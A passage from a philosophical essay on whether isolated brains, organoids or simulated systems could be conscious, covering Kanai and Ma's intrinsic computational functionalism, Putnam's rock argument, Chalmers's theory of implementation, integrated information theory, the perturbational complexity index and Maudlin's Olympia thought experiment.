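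Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, make the contrast between boundary and wiring more precise. They mainly address the objection that a simulated brain can't be conscious, just as simulated water can't make anything wet. They reply that calling something a simulation doesn't settle whether it is conscious. If consciousness is computational at all, it depends on whether the machine itself has the relevant causal organisation, rather than having it only under a description an observer has chosen.

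In earlier work they had compared states only by their effects at the boundary. Let δ*(x, w) be the state that a system reaches from state x after a sequence of inputs w, and let o give the output for each state. Two states x and y are then equivalent if no sequence of inputs would lead to different outputs:

x ~ y if and only if o(δ*(x, w)) = o(δ*(y, w)) for every w

Once the inputs and outputs are fixed, this definition doesn't require an observer to interpret the states, but it treats very different mechanisms as the same. Kanai and Ma now replace it with a "mechanism-enriched" definition. Under this definition, two states are equivalent only if every admissible intervention, including interventions on internal parts, would have the same effects on the internal parts and the outputs from either state.

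They illustrate the difference with a system that has two binary variables, x and y, an input u, and an output equal to x. At each step the variables change as follows:

x′ = y and y′ = x ⊕ u

The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", so the new y is 1 when exactly one of x and u is 1. Three devices could turn the same inputs into the same outputs. The first has two registers that keep updating each other in a loop. The second has no loop and uses a fresh pair of components for each step, up to some maximum number of steps. The third looks up the outputs in a table. To hold y at 1 in the first device, an experimenter clamps one register, and this affects everything that follows. In the second, she has to clamp a series of components, because no single one plays the role of y throughout. The table may contain nothing that corresponds to y.

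The looped device also shows why the choice of definition matters for an island. If we cut the output wire, all four states become equivalent at the boundary, since none ever produces an output. But the states still behave differently inside the device. With the input fixed at 0, the registers swap values at each step, so (0,0) and (1,1) stay the same while (0,1) and (1,0) alternate.

Kanai and Ma's central result is that if conscious properties depend only on a system's intrinsic causal and computational organisation, then any system with the same organisation has the same conscious properties, whether biological, artificial or simulated. They acknowledge that this follows almost immediately from their definitions, and that their main contribution is their account of what "the same organisation" means.

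That account doesn't settle whether islands are conscious. Two systems have the same organisation only if both their states and their possible inputs correspond, so a brain that has lost its inputs no longer has the same organisation as a connected one. Kanai and Ma say that the body and environment belong in the comparison if consciousness depends on them. A functionalist who thinks that isolation leaves experience intact therefore has to show that consciousness doesn't depend on the body and environment, which she can't derive from the theorem.

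### What the definition of pain loses

If we delete the three clauses about inputs and outputs from Block's toy definition of pain, what remains is:

x is in pain if and only if ∃F₁ ∃F₂ [F₁ causes F₂, and x has F₁]

Being in pain is now just being in a state that causes another state. By this definition, a kettle on a stove is in pain, because getting hotter causes it to boil. The definition also fails to distinguish pain from other mental states. If a similar theory includes the claim that hunger causes irritability, and we keep only that claim, hunger has the same definition as pain.

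A richer theory would better distinguish pain from other states. If it described a thousand states, pain might be the only one with a particular pattern of causes and effects among the others, and the definition would then pick out its position in that network. Functionalists would also avoid Block's dilemma about how to describe inputs and outputs, but their theory would be more liberal, since an economy could have a mind even without credits or debits to serve as its inputs and outputs.

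But a position in a network may not be enough to define anything. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a similar doubt about Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. Suppose I claim that there are five things and a relation that links them in a line. Any five coins would make this true, because I can list them in any order and let the relation hold between each coin and the next. In logic any set of ordered pairs counts as a relation, so such a relation exists for any five things, and I have told you only how many things there are.

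This objection would defeat a functionalist who replaced the word "causes" with a variable as well:

x is in pain if and only if ∃R ∃F₁ ∃F₂ [F₁ bears R to F₂, and x has F₁]

If a functionalist removes the word "causes" from her definition, anything with two properties satisfies it. But she has no reason to remove it. Causation isn't a mental notion, and Lewis allowed "because" among the terms that people understand before they learn a theory. Listing coins doesn't make one coin cause another, so a definition that keeps "causes" can be false of a system with the right number of parts, and therefore isn't empty in Newman's sense.

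The functionalist still has to say what counts as a state. If any arbitrary collection of physical conditions counts, it is easy to find states that follow one another in the required order, as Putnam did in his proof that every ordinary object implements every automaton. Kanai and Ma exclude such collections by restricting how we may group a system's physical conditions into states. Among other things, interventions must move the system between groups in lawful ways, and the present group, together with any intervention and input, must determine the next group. They admit that several groupings can meet these requirements, some finer than others, and that they have no principle for choosing the one that matters to consciousness.

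### Two states with one role

Even if we agree on the states and the causal relations, two states can have exactly the same role. For example, two units, A and B, might each be on (1) at the next moment if the other is off (0) now, and off if the other is on.

| State now (A, B) | Next state |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

The first two states are stable. The others alternate if both units change at exactly the same time, but if one is a little quicker, the pair soon settles into a stable state. Engineers use circuits like this to store a single bit.

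We can now attach two sensors to the pair. A signal from the damage sensor turns A on and B off, and a signal from the warmth sensor does the reverse. The units stay as the last signal left them, so (1,0) means damage and (0,1) means warmth. If we cut the wires from the sensors, the pair remains in one of these states, but nothing in its internal relations makes (1,0) the damage state. In both states, one unit is on and keeps the other off. We could swap the names A and B throughout the table without changing the rules it describes. If we had crossed the wires at the start, (1,0) would have meant warmth, but the relations between the units would have been the same.

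The states do differ physically, because a different unit is on in each. But a functionalist can't classify one state as pain on the grounds that it occurs in one piece of silicon rather than another, just as she couldn't use the lever's position to tell S1 from S2 in the drinks machine. She might appeal to the system's history or to what the sensors would do if reconnected, but neither is part of the internal role.

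In a companion paper, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) give a test that leads to the same result. A property is intrinsic to a system only if the system keeps it under every renaming of the variables that preserves the dynamics. They compare this to a triangle, whose angles stay the same if we swap the axes of the graph. Exchanging A and B preserves the dynamics and doesn't affect whether the pair is in a stable state, but it does exchange the damage state and the warmth state. By this test, the difference between damage and warmth is not intrinsic to the two units.

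Someone who defines experiences by internal roles alone would therefore have to say that the two states feel the same, if they feel like anything. To call one pain and the other a sensation of warmth, she would have to add something to the definition. This hardly matters for two switches, which nobody thinks are conscious, but it would be a serious problem if the states of a whole brain came in such pairs.

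Connections to the outside often break a system's symmetries. In Kanai and Ma's looped device, the input enters at y and the output leaves from x. If the input is fixed at 0 and the output wire is missing, we can swap x and y without changing the dynamics, so (0,1) and (1,0) have the same role. We can also swap all 0s and 1s, so (0,0) and (1,1) have the same role too. Letting the input vary again removes the first symmetry, because the input affects y directly and x only a step later, but the second remains until the output wire is restored.

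A defender of internal roles can reply that large networks are rarely symmetric. Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi proved in 1963 that the proportion of networks whose nodes can be exchanged without changing the pattern of connections approaches zero as the networks grow. Connections in a brain also vary in strength, and an exchange would have to preserve all the strengths too. Functionalists make a similar reply to the suggestion that one person's colour experiences could be swapped around relative to another's without changing how the experiences are related. Colours don't seem to be interchangeable in this way. For example, darkened orange looks brown, but darkened blue still looks blue.

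But a large network can still be symmetric. One of Ma and Kanai's examples is a Hopfield network, whose units influence one another until they settle into one of several stored patterns. In the standard version, whose units take the values +1 and −1 and have no thresholds, reversing every unit in a stable pattern produces another stable pattern. Each pattern therefore has the same role as its negative, however large the network is and however irregular its connections are.

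A slight asymmetry may not help much either. If A suppresses B a little more strongly than B suppresses A, the two stable states have different roles, but it is hard to believe that so small a difference could make one pain and the other warmth. To allow for imperfect copies of a brain, Kanai and Ma consider an assumption that would rule this out. For some fixed number L, the difference between two systems' conscious properties is never more than L times the difference between their organisations. If the same holds for two states of one system, the experiences must become more alike as their roles do.

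A unique role also doesn't tell us which experience a state is. Suppose only one state of an isolated human brain occupies a certain position in the network. We can call that state pain because injury causes the state in that position when a brain has a body. The input then helps us identify the state, although it isn't part of what makes the state feel as it does. This is a sensible way to describe an isolated human brain, but it doesn't help with an organoid or a machine that resembles no connected system. Its structure might fix what it feels, but we would be no more able to describe the feeling than to say what Pelczar's aliens think.

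### Is this still functionalism?

Integrated information theory (IIT) also locates experience in a system's causal power over itself, and its supporters contrast it with functionalism. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) begin with features that they think every experience has, such as unity. From these they infer that a conscious system must affect itself as a whole, in a way that we can't reduce to the effects of its separate parts. To measure this, they look for the division of the system that least changes its causal power over itself. The size of that change is the system's integrated information, φ. They identify an experience with the complete structure of causes and effects that the system's parts specify within it.

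The theory has no special difficulty with islands, because Albantakis and colleagues treat everything outside the system as a fixed background condition. It even allows for an experience in a network whose units are all silent, provided they can still fire. Albantakis and colleagues suggest this might be an experience of empty space or "pure presence". Functionalists will find such a case harder to describe, since they identify a mental state by what it tends to cause, and a silent network may cause only its own continued silence.

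Albantakis and colleagues argue that systems with the same function can differ in experience. They describe three circuits, each with three binary units, that could control a tollbooth by counting eight coins before opening the gate. All three respond to coins in the same way and pass through the same cycle of eight overall states, but their units are connected differently. Φ, the sum of the integrated information of all the components of a circuit's causal structure, is 21.01 for the first circuit and 3.64 for the second. The third doesn't form a single system, because one unit affects the other two but they don't affect it. According to IIT, the three circuits are therefore not equivalent in experience.

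This is a good objection to functionalists who describe a system only by its overall states, as the tables of early machine functionalism did. It doesn't apply to Chalmers's version, which describes how each component depends on the others. At that level, the three circuits have different organisations. IIT also keeps part of functionalism's original appeal, because it allows that a silicon brain could be conscious. In *What we are is more than what we do*, Albantakis and Tononi (2021) argue that consciousness depends on what a system is, not what it does, but they would accept that a silicon brain was conscious if it met IIT's requirements and had a causal structure very like that of a human brain.

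The two approaches disagree more sharply about computers. Albantakis and Tononi analyse a computer's physical parts and conclude that even an extremely detailed simulation of a brain would be unconscious, because the hardware would break up into many small systems with little causal structure. Kanai and Ma reply that treating the hardware elements as the units is already a choice, and that the machine might have the relevant organisation at a coarser scale. IIT permits a system to be conscious only at the scale where integrated information is greatest, whereas Kanai and Ma leave open that it could be conscious at several scales.

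Whether a theory of internal roles counts as functionalism depends partly on how functionalism is defined. If it is the view that a state's causal role makes it mental, whatever the system is made of, such a theory qualifies and IIT comes close. If the role must also explain behaviour, as Lewis thought, neither qualifies.

The unfolding argument, which Adrien Doerig and colleagues published in 2019, also challenges theories that tie consciousness to internal causal structure. For any network with loops, some network without loops produces the same outputs from the same inputs, at least for a limited time. Kanai and Ma's chain of fresh components is a small example. IIT assigns a φ of zero to every network without loops, so it implies that a conscious network could have an unconscious counterpart that behaves identically. But experiments on consciousness rely on what subjects report, and the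 two networks would give the same reports. Doerig and colleagues conclude that such theories are either false or outside the scope of science.

Supporters of IIT accept that a system without loops can produce the same behaviour as one with them. Albantakis and Tononi use this point to argue that sophisticated behaviour doesn't establish consciousness. In a 2020 reply, Negro defended starting from experience rather than from third-person evidence. Kanai and Ma accept that the two networks, one with loops and one without, are equivalent at the boundary, but point out that intervening on their internal parts would reveal a difference. They are right, but Doerig and colleagues can still ask how we would know that a difference in mechanism was also a difference in experience.

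The unfolding argument has a consequence for islands that its supporters probably don't want. All islands have the same input-output behaviour, because none of them responds to anything. If only such behaviour could count as evidence, we could have no evidence to distinguish a nightmare in an isolated brain from dreamless sleep, or even from a jar of dead tissue. Yet Colombo and colleagues' recordings seem to be a reason to doubt that disconnected cortex is conscious. Anyone who agrees already accepts evidence about experience from inside a system that has no behaviour to observe.

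## What an isolated system would do: counterfactuals without inputs

If the evidence about an isolated system has to come from inside it, a functionalist needs to say which internal facts give the system one functional organisation and not another. If she describes that organisation as an automaton, she needs to say what makes the system implement that automaton, which is harder when the system is isolated. With a connected machine, we can vary the inputs and check whether it changes state as the automaton's table requires. A table with ten states and five inputs has fifty entries to check. Without inputs, the table has only ten entries, one for each state, and someone who only watches the system may see a few of them.

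Bayne and colleagues describe a real example, in which Timofeev and colleagues cut slabs of cortex off from the rest of the brain. A slab of 10 by 6 millimetres produced only sporadic activity, with ten seconds or more between events. A slab of 30 by 20 millimetres developed a slow oscillation of about one cycle per second, like that of dreamless sleep. If we write A for the active phase of each cycle and B for the quiet phase, the larger slab runs through ABABABA. A flashing bicycle light runs through the same sequence, and Hilary Putnam argued that a rock does too.

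### Putnam's proof

Putnam set out the argument in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). He considers a physical system, such as a rock, between 12:00 and 12:07, and an automaton without inputs that alternates between two states, A and B. The proof has four steps:

1. The rock's complete physical state, down to the last particle, is never exactly the same twice. Gravity and radiation from natural clocks keep reaching the rock and changing it slightly.
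2. Divide the period into seven minutes. Let s₁ be the set of all the complete states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second minute, and so on up to s₇. Because no complete state recurs, these sets don't overlap.
3. Define A as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇", and B as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆".
4. The rock is then in A for the first minute, in B for the second, and so on. Its states run through ABABABA, as the automaton requires.

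Putnam also argues that being in A causes the rock to enter B, since the laws of nature and the conditions around the rock determine what it does next. The proof works for any rock and any automaton without inputs. For example, to get ABCABCA, we would group s₁ with s₄ and s₇, s₂ with s₅, and s₃ with s₆. Putnam concludes that every ordinary open system implements every automaton without inputs. If implementing the right automaton were enough for having a mind, a rock would have a mind.

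The proof covers islands of awareness as well, because "open" here means open to physical influence, and no island is free of that.

Many respectable physical states group together arrangements that have little in common. *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation* (Sprevak 2012) gives the examples of a rock's thermal energy and its electric charge. So the lack of similarity between s₁, s₃, s₅ and s₇ doesn't show that "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" isn't a real state of the rock. Chalmers doubts that any objective distinction between natural and unnatural states could support that objection, and he looks for the mistake elsewhere.

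### What inputs and outputs would add

Putnam limited his claim about rocks to automata without inputs and outputs. We can group a rock's internal states as we like, but we can't treat just any change at its surface as a typed question or a spoken answer. For automata with inputs and outputs, he claimed only that a system implements every automaton with the same input-output behavior.

This weaker claim would still be a serious problem for functionalists. Chalmers imagines one automaton that outputs zero whatever number it receives, and another that does the same after working out at length whether the number is prime. If Putnam is right, anything that implements the first also implements the second. Functional organisation would then be no more than behaviour, and Putnam concluded that functionalism, if correct, "would imply behaviorism".

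If an automaton describes a waking person, the requirement to match its inputs and outputs at least excludes rocks. When the automaton has no inputs or outputs, there is nothing to match, so every system meets the requirement. The weaker claim then reduces to the original result that any system implements any such automaton.

### States the system never visits

In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers makes the same kind of objection to Putnam's rock that Block made to the bucket of water. Whenever the rock was in state A that day, it went on to state B, but to implement the automaton it would have to do so no matter how it got into state A.

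Putnam's construction fails this test in two ways. The first concerns the transitions that did occur. If a little more sunlight had fallen on the rock at 12:03, it might have entered a state outside both A and B. Putnam says a being with unlimited mathematical ability could deduce the rock's next state, but he lets this being know the conditions around the rock during both the present minute and the next. Chalmers objects that this information can't be derived from the fact that the rock is in A.

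The other failure concerns transitions that never occurred. Suppose the automaton's table also includes transitions from C to D and from D to E. A run of ABABABA never reaches these states, so Putnam's method doesn't specify which physical states of the rock correspond to them. Chalmers therefore revises the definition of implementation. Every state in the table must correspond to some physical state, and for every transition from P to Q, a physical state corresponding to P must be such that it would cause one corresponding to Q. Kanai and Ma also require the correspondence to hold across a range of inputs and disturbances, so a single recorded run isn't enough to establish it.

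Putnam answered one objection of this sort. Some philosophers analyse causation by asking what would have happened without the cause, and they answer by looking to the possible worlds most similar to ours. Putnam replied that "similar" is too vague for this purpose. But Chalmers's conditionals don't need a measure of similarity because, like laws of nature, they hold in all or nearly all circumstances, not only in those closest to the actual ones.

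The revised definition makes implementation depend partly on things that never happen. Tim Maudlin has argued that these cannot matter to experience. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) includes the problem among fourteen challenges to the possibility of consciousness in digital systems.

### The clock and the dial

Chalmers then shows that even his revised definition is too easy to satisfy. Suppose an object contains a clock and a dial. Chalmers' clock is any part that reliably passes through a series of states, whatever happens around it. His dial is a part that can be in many states and stays in whichever one we set. Let [*i*, *j*] be the condition in which the clock is in state *i* and the dial is at setting *j*.

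With the dial at 1, the object passes through [1,1], [2,1], [3,1] and so on. We pair these conditions with the states the automaton visits on its actual run. If the run misses some of the automaton's states, we choose one of them, pair it with [1,2], and pair [2,2], [3,2] and so on with the states that follow it. We repeat this with further dial settings until every state of the automaton is paired with a condition. If the object were in any of these conditions, it would move to one that corresponds to the automaton's next state, as the revised definition requires.

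Nearly all objects have a clock and a dial. The marks on a rock can serve as a dial, and Sprevak notes that we could supply a clock by putting a wristwatch inside the object. So an ordinary object still implements every automaton without inputs, even when we count what it would have done in other circumstances. Chalmers thinks the problem is that these automata are far too simple in structure to describe a mind. Without inputs, each state can lead to only one next state, so an automaton's states form a line that ends in a loop, or at most a few such lines.

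A clock and dial can't implement an automaton that takes inputs, because the clock would make the same transitions whatever the input was. But a system with the right inputs and outputs can implement one if it also has a dial and a complete record of its past inputs. Chalmers remarks that two people who behave alike would therefore implement the same automata as long as each carried a video camera and a dial.

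### States made of parts

Chalmers concludes that the problem comes from treating each state as a single item with no internal structure. He proposes combinatorial state automata, which describe a system's causal topology. Each state of such an automaton is a list of values, one for each component. To implement the automaton, a physical system must have a separate part for each component, and the parts must affect one another as the automaton's rules specify.

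A small example shows what this adds. Take three units in a ring, each of which is either on (1) or off (0). At every step, each unit copies the one before it, and the first copies the third. If the units are now in states *a*, *b* and *c*, the rule is:

(*a*, *b*, *c*) → (*c*, *a*, *b*)

If only the first unit is on, the ring passes through 100, 010 and 001 and then returns to 100. It visits three of its eight possible states and would never reach the others by itself. If someone switched on the second unit while the ring was in 100, the state would become 110, and the ring would then pass through 011 and 101 before returning to 110. In either of the two remaining states, 000 and 111, the ring would stay as it is.

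If we ignore the units and treat the eight states as single items, a twelve-hour clock and a knob with four settings implement the same automaton. Let each step take an hour, and pair the states as follows:

| Knob setting | 1, 4, 7 or 10 o'clock | 2, 5, 8 or 11 o'clock | 3, 6, 9 or 12 o'clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 010 | 001 |
| 2 | 110 | 011 | 101 |
| 3 | 000 | 000 | 000 |
| 4 | 111 | 111 | 111 |

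Every transition is correct, including those that would occur at knob settings nobody uses. But no part of this device corresponds to the ring's second unit. Suppose the knob is at 1. To flip the second unit, we have to turn the knob to 2 at one o'clock (changing 100 to 110), turn it to 3 at two o'clock (010 to 000), and both turn it to 2 and move the clock's hand at three o'clock (001 to 011). In the ring, we would flip the same unit each time. Chalmers's definition therefore counts the ring as an implementation but excludes the clock and knob.

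Flipping a unit can also distinguish the ring from a row of three lamps that a timer switches on in turn. Both display 100, 010, 001. If we switch on the second lamp by hand during the first step, the row shows 110, but the timer then moves it to 010 as usual. In the ring, the same change travels from unit to unit and never disappears.

None of this requires the ring to have inputs or outputs. We had to imagine a coin behind the weld to say what the welded drinks machine would do, and new nerves and a body to say what a paralysed patient's brain state would do. For the ring, we only need to imagine one of its own units in a different state. Flipping a unit doesn't count as an input, because an input appears in the automaton's rules in addition to its states, and the flip only puts the ring into one of the eight states that the rules already cover.

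Chalmers applies this to people who are blind, deaf and paralysed, who might seem to show that a mind doesn't need an automaton with inputs. He offers two ways to describe them. The first counts stimulation of the optic nerve or the visual cortex as input, since such stimulation would change the person's state in complex ways. The second describes the brain as an automaton made of many components, which needs no inputs because it is still true that "if this neuron were in a different state" others would respond.

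The second description suits islands better because it doesn't require us to decide which neurons count as inputs. An organoid may have no region that corresponds to a visual cortex, but its neurons do affect one another. Bayne and colleagues cite experiments showing that such effects can survive isolation. Researchers removed the brains of guinea pigs and kept them alive at low temperature. Electrical signals still passed through circuits of several synapses, and the connections could still change in strength.

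Nobody could test every possible state of a large system. A ring of a hundred units has more than 10³⁰ states. But each unit depends only on its neighbour, so an experimenter could check the rule for one unit at a time and then work out what the whole ring would do from any state. The same method applies in principle to neurons, but it would be much harder because each neuron may depend on thousands of others.

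By testing the rules in this way, we can learn which automaton the ring implements, but not what any of its states means. Since we can rotate the ring without changing its rules, the states 100, 010 and 001 have the same role, like the damage and warmth states of the two switches.

### How secure is the reply?

Chalmers admits that his definition still lets in some false implementations. One example is a system with three components, each of which stores a complete record of what all three contained a moment earlier. We can pair these records with the states of any three-component automaton, since we can work out from each record what the next state ought to be. But the records triple in length at every step, and after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length. A system with as many components as a brain would outgrow the universe in a fraction of a second. No real rock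 could store such records, but Chalmers still thinks the definition should exclude such a system, perhaps by requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition.

Sprevak mainly objects to Chalmers's requirement that each component occupy its own region of space. He argues that a machine can store several values in one place by using signals of different frequencies, as radio does. Computers also move data around in memory without altering the computation.

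Sprevak does not think separate regions are enough either. He divides an arbitrary object into neighbouring regions and applies Putnam's proof to each. Whatever happens at the border between two regions can count as the output of one and the input of the other. The object then appears to implement an automaton with as many components as there are regions.

This second argument is less convincing as it stands. If a rock implemented the ring, changing the region that stood for the second unit would have to change the third region in the right way a moment later, whatever the first region was doing. Sprevak says his result isn't hard to extend to such conditionals, but he doesn't give the construction, and Chalmers's ever-growing records suggest the extension would be difficult.

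Sprevak nevertheless thinks that the independence of components is the right idea and that it only needs a better account. He suggests that whether components are independent depends on what they represent. On this view, if an island's states represent things because of their past or present links with the world, we couldn't find out what the island computes by examining it alone.

Schiller's *The Swapping Constraint* discusses another worry, Peter Godfrey-Smith's 2009 argument that we can make any sufficiently complex object behave like an intelligent agent by changing the devices that handle its inputs and outputs. His example is a bucket of water that sells Coke. Each coin dropped into the bucket makes a unique pattern of ripples, and a device at the surface translates each pattern into the correct response, such as releasing a can. The bucket then satisfies the simple definition of implementation,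 including its counterfactual requirements. Godfrey-Smith concludes that we need a limit on which physical states may count as the same computational state.

Schiller proposes such a limit. Two physical states count as one computational state only if we could swap them without disturbing the system's overall pattern of behaviour. The bucket fails this test because a swap would change the ripples, and someone would have to readjust the device that translates them. An isolated bucket has no such device, so the computation can't be happening there instead of in the bucket. But Schiller's reason for excluding the bucket depends on the device, so he would need a different reason to exclude an isolated bucket.

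*Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* lists a dozen philosophers who have defended computational theories of mind against arguments like Putnam's. One of them, Matthias Scheutz, concluded in 1999 that we can't block Putnam's theorem if we start by matching physical states to computational ones. He proposed starting with functions that a physical theory already describes, such as those relating the voltages at different points in an electronic circuit. We then couldn't invent a state like "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" afterwards. This seems promising for isolated tissue, since physiologists already have theories of how one neuron's activity affects another's, and these don't involve the senses.

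Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, argues that theories of implementation that exclude rocks still allow one physical system to implement several complex automata at once. Chalmers accepts this and suggests that such a system could have more than one mind.

### Measuring the response to a disturbance

Neuroscientists already stimulate brains directly and record the response. To measure the perturbational complexity index (PCI), which Adenauer Casali and colleagues introduced in 2013, researchers hold a magnetic coil against the scalp and deliver a brief pulse that stimulates a patch of cortex. They record the brain's electrical response with EEG and average it over many pulses. They then work out where and when the response rises above the background activity, and measure how far a computer can compress the resulting pattern.

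A response that stays near the coil, or in which every region does the same thing, gives a pattern that is easy to compress and receives a low score. The score is high only if the response spreads widely and differs between regions. In 2016 Silvia Casarotto and colleagues set the threshold for consciousness in humans at 0.31, the value that best separated conscious from unconscious states in a reference group of 150 people.

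The pulse goes straight to the cortex and electrodes record the response there, so the test doesn't depend on the senses or the muscles. In this respect it is like flipping a unit in the ring and watching where the change goes. Bayne and colleagues therefore proposed using PCI and similar measures to look for islands of awareness.

One of two objections that Cecconi, Laureys and Annen raised in *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?* (2020) is that the proposal reduces consciousness to a single quantity. They accept that a complex enough response may be necessary for consciousness, but see no evidence that it is sufficient. Experience seems to involve, among other things, a first-person point of view and a sense of being in the present, and a complexity score might not capture either. The score also would not show whether an island experiences its states as its own, which may be necessary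 for suffering.

Their other objection was that a threshold established in one kind of system may mean something else in another. When researchers electrically stimulated slices of visual cortex in a dish, a version of the index adapted for slices gave 0.2, a value that would indicate unconsciousness in a human patient. Cecconi and colleagues compare this to taking a bird's temperature. A resting woman with a temperature of 40°C is ill, but that is normal for many birds, so to find the right threshold for birds we need some other way to tell whether a bird is healthy. We would likewise need some other way to tell whether an island is conscious, and islands can't provide reports.

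In their reply, *From Complexity to Consciousness*, Bayne and colleagues agree that consciousness has many dimensions but deny that this counts against a single measure. A complexity score can be a sign of consciousness without defining it, just as crying is a sign of pain but not its definition. They also agree that the slice scores shouldn't be compared directly with human ones, because the two versions of the measure use different techniques at different scales.

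They gave three answers to the worry about calibration. First, people who attribute consciousness to animals also rely on signs first validated in humans. Second, isolated brains and organoids are made of neurons, as our brains are, so doubts about whether other materials can support consciousness don't arise. Third, complexity measures are meant to explain features of experience, such as its unity and richness, and not just to correlate with consciousness.

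These answers work better for some islands than for others. A disconnected hemisphere is human cortex inside a human skull, so researchers could test it with a similar coil and similar electrodes. The threshold might still need adjusting, because half a brain has fewer regions that could respond differently. An organoid is much smaller and would need a different version of the index, so the bird objection applies in full. The point about neurons doesn't help with an artificial system, and Bayne and colleagues themselves contrast their cases with silicon-based AI. Their third answer depends on the theory that consciousness requires both unity and variety. Someone who doubts that theory has no reason to trust the score when nobody can check it against reports.

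### Why a complexity score is not a functional role

Even a perfectly calibrated score would show only that a system was conscious. To learn which mental states it has, a functionalist also needs specific conditionals about what would cause each state and what the state would lead to, but the score reduces all the responses to one number. Just as a recipe and a letter can compress to files of the same size, two brains could have the same score although their parts affected one another in quite different ways.

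Averaging over many pulses also hides brief events. A one-second pang of fear would hardly affect the result, even though its functional role consists in what it does during that second and shortly afterwards. A magnetic pulse affects many neurons at once, so it tests very few of the conditionals that Chalmers's definition requires. A high score from an isolated hemisphere would be evidence that its parts still interacted in a rich and varied way, but we couldn't infer from it whether the hemisphere was in pain.

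Unlike the score, the recordings used to calculate it show which regions responded to each pulse, in what order and how strongly. If researchers had stimulated the same places before a hemispherotomy, while the patient could still describe what she felt, they could check whether the isolated hemisphere responded in the same pattern. A matching pattern would be much better evidence about particular roles than a matching score, though it would still rely on what those responses did when the hemisphere was connected to the body.

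## Whether unused connections can matter to present experience

Chalmers describes what an isolated system computes by saying what each part would do if the other parts were in different states. Most of these situations never arise, but what the parts would do in them distinguishes the three-unit ring, for example, from a row of lamps on a timer. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, argues that such unrealised possibilities cannot determine whether a system is having an experience. A toothache begins and ends at particular times, and it seems to depend only on what happens in the sufferer's brain during that period. If Maudlin is right, a functionalist can't show that an isolated brain is conscious by describing what it would do in other circumstances.

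### Maudlin's Olympia

Maudlin's target is the theory that a system is conscious because of the program it runs. He argues that anyone who holds this theory must accept the first two of these claims, and that they conflict with the third:

1. For each kind of experience there is some program, and some run of it, such that any machine going through that run has the experience.
2. A system has an experience only if it is performing a nontrivial computation.
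3. If two systems go through exactly the same physical activity over a period, they have the same experiences during it.

Maudlin calls the last claim the supervenience thesis. He needs only one consequence of it, that putting an object near a system can't change the system's experience if the two never interact.

To show the conflict, Maudlin describes two machines. One of them, Klara, is a Turing machine whose program supposedly produces, say, a toothache. Its material doesn't matter, though he imagines clockwork, perhaps as large as the solar system. Its tape is a row of water troughs, where a full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. Klara reads a trough by lowering a float into it, and then fills it, drains it or leaves it alone.

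Once we fix Klara's starting state and the water in the troughs, we can work out in advance where Klara will go and what it will do there. Maudlin rearranges the troughs in the order Klara visits them. If Klara visits a trough twice, he puts another trough at the later position and joins the two with a pipe. An arm that simply travels from left to right, opening some drains and running water from a hose into other troughs, can then make every change that Klara would make.

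Suppose part of the program drains each full trough and fills each empty one, and the next four troughs are full, empty, empty and full. Klara checks each trough before acting, while the arm drains, fills, fills and drains without checking. If the second trough had been full, Klara would have drained it, but the arm would have added more water. Because the arm does the same thing whatever the troughs contain, it isn't running the program, and claim 2 implies that it has no toothache.

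Maudlin then adds a way for the machine to respond if the water levels are different, which the arm alone cannot do. At each trough he puts a float, latched at the height the water will have on this run. The arm releases the latch as it passes. If the water is at that height, the float stays where it is. Otherwise the float moves and pulls a chain, which removes a block of wood from the gears of a spare copy of Klara. That copy is already in the state the program requires at this step, so it takes over, and another chain stops the arm. There is a spare copy for every step, and one more to carry on when the arm reaches the end. Maudlin calls the whole assembly Olympia.

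Olympia would respond correctly to any tape. It therefore runs the program, and claim 1 implies that it has a toothache while the arm passes along the original troughs. But during that run the floats and chains don't move, and every spare copy stays frozen. The arm would move in the same way without the spare copies, but then there would be no toothache. So the toothache depends on machinery that takes no part in what happens, which contradicts claim 3.

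Maudlin also gives two cases with much smaller changes, since one might suspect that removing so much machinery would physically affect the arm. In one, he hangs a thin piece of metal between the gears of each spare copy, without letting it touch anything. The gears would now jam against the metal if the wooden block came out, so Olympia no longer runs the program. In the other, the chains slowly rust while Olympia repeats the same run. The theory implies that the toothache stops once the chains are so weak that they would snap if a float pulled them, although the arm moves exactly as it did before.

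Maudlin argues that the activity is not made different by what would have happened in other circumstances. He uses the example of a pinball machine, where a ball released in the same way always takes the same path. Removing pins that the ball never touches might change the path of a ball released differently, but it doesn't change the original ball's path. A physicist would explain that path in the same way with or without those pins.

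Maudlin allows that a brain of silicon, or even of water pipes, might be conscious if its parts affected one another in the same pattern as neurons do, so he doesn't conclude that consciousness requires living tissue. He objects that a program specifies less than this pattern. The intact chain and the rusted one both hang slack and differ only in what they would do under other conditions. His conclusion is therefore a problem for functionalists who define a mental state by conditionals, but those who define it by its actual causes and effects can accept it.

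Olympia doesn't obviously satisfy Chalmers's definition, which uses conditionals. Like the clock and knob that imitated the ring, Olympia has no single part that corresponds to one of Klara's gears throughout the run. Each spare copy has its own gear instead, and moving that gear would not affect the next step, because the copy is frozen and the arm moves on regardless. A defender of Chalmers can therefore deny that Olympia has Klara's organisation. But Maudlin has another case involving an ordinary brain.

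### The silent synapse

Imagine that neuroscientists can record the firing of every neuron in a person's brain. They record the same brain twice and get identical results, but between the recordings someone cuts a synapse that carried no signal during the first. Maudlin says the researchers should surely conclude that the person had the same experience both times. But cutting the synapse changed what the brain would have done had other neurons fired. Someone who ties experience to the computation therefore has to allow that the person might have been conscious during the first recording and not during the second.

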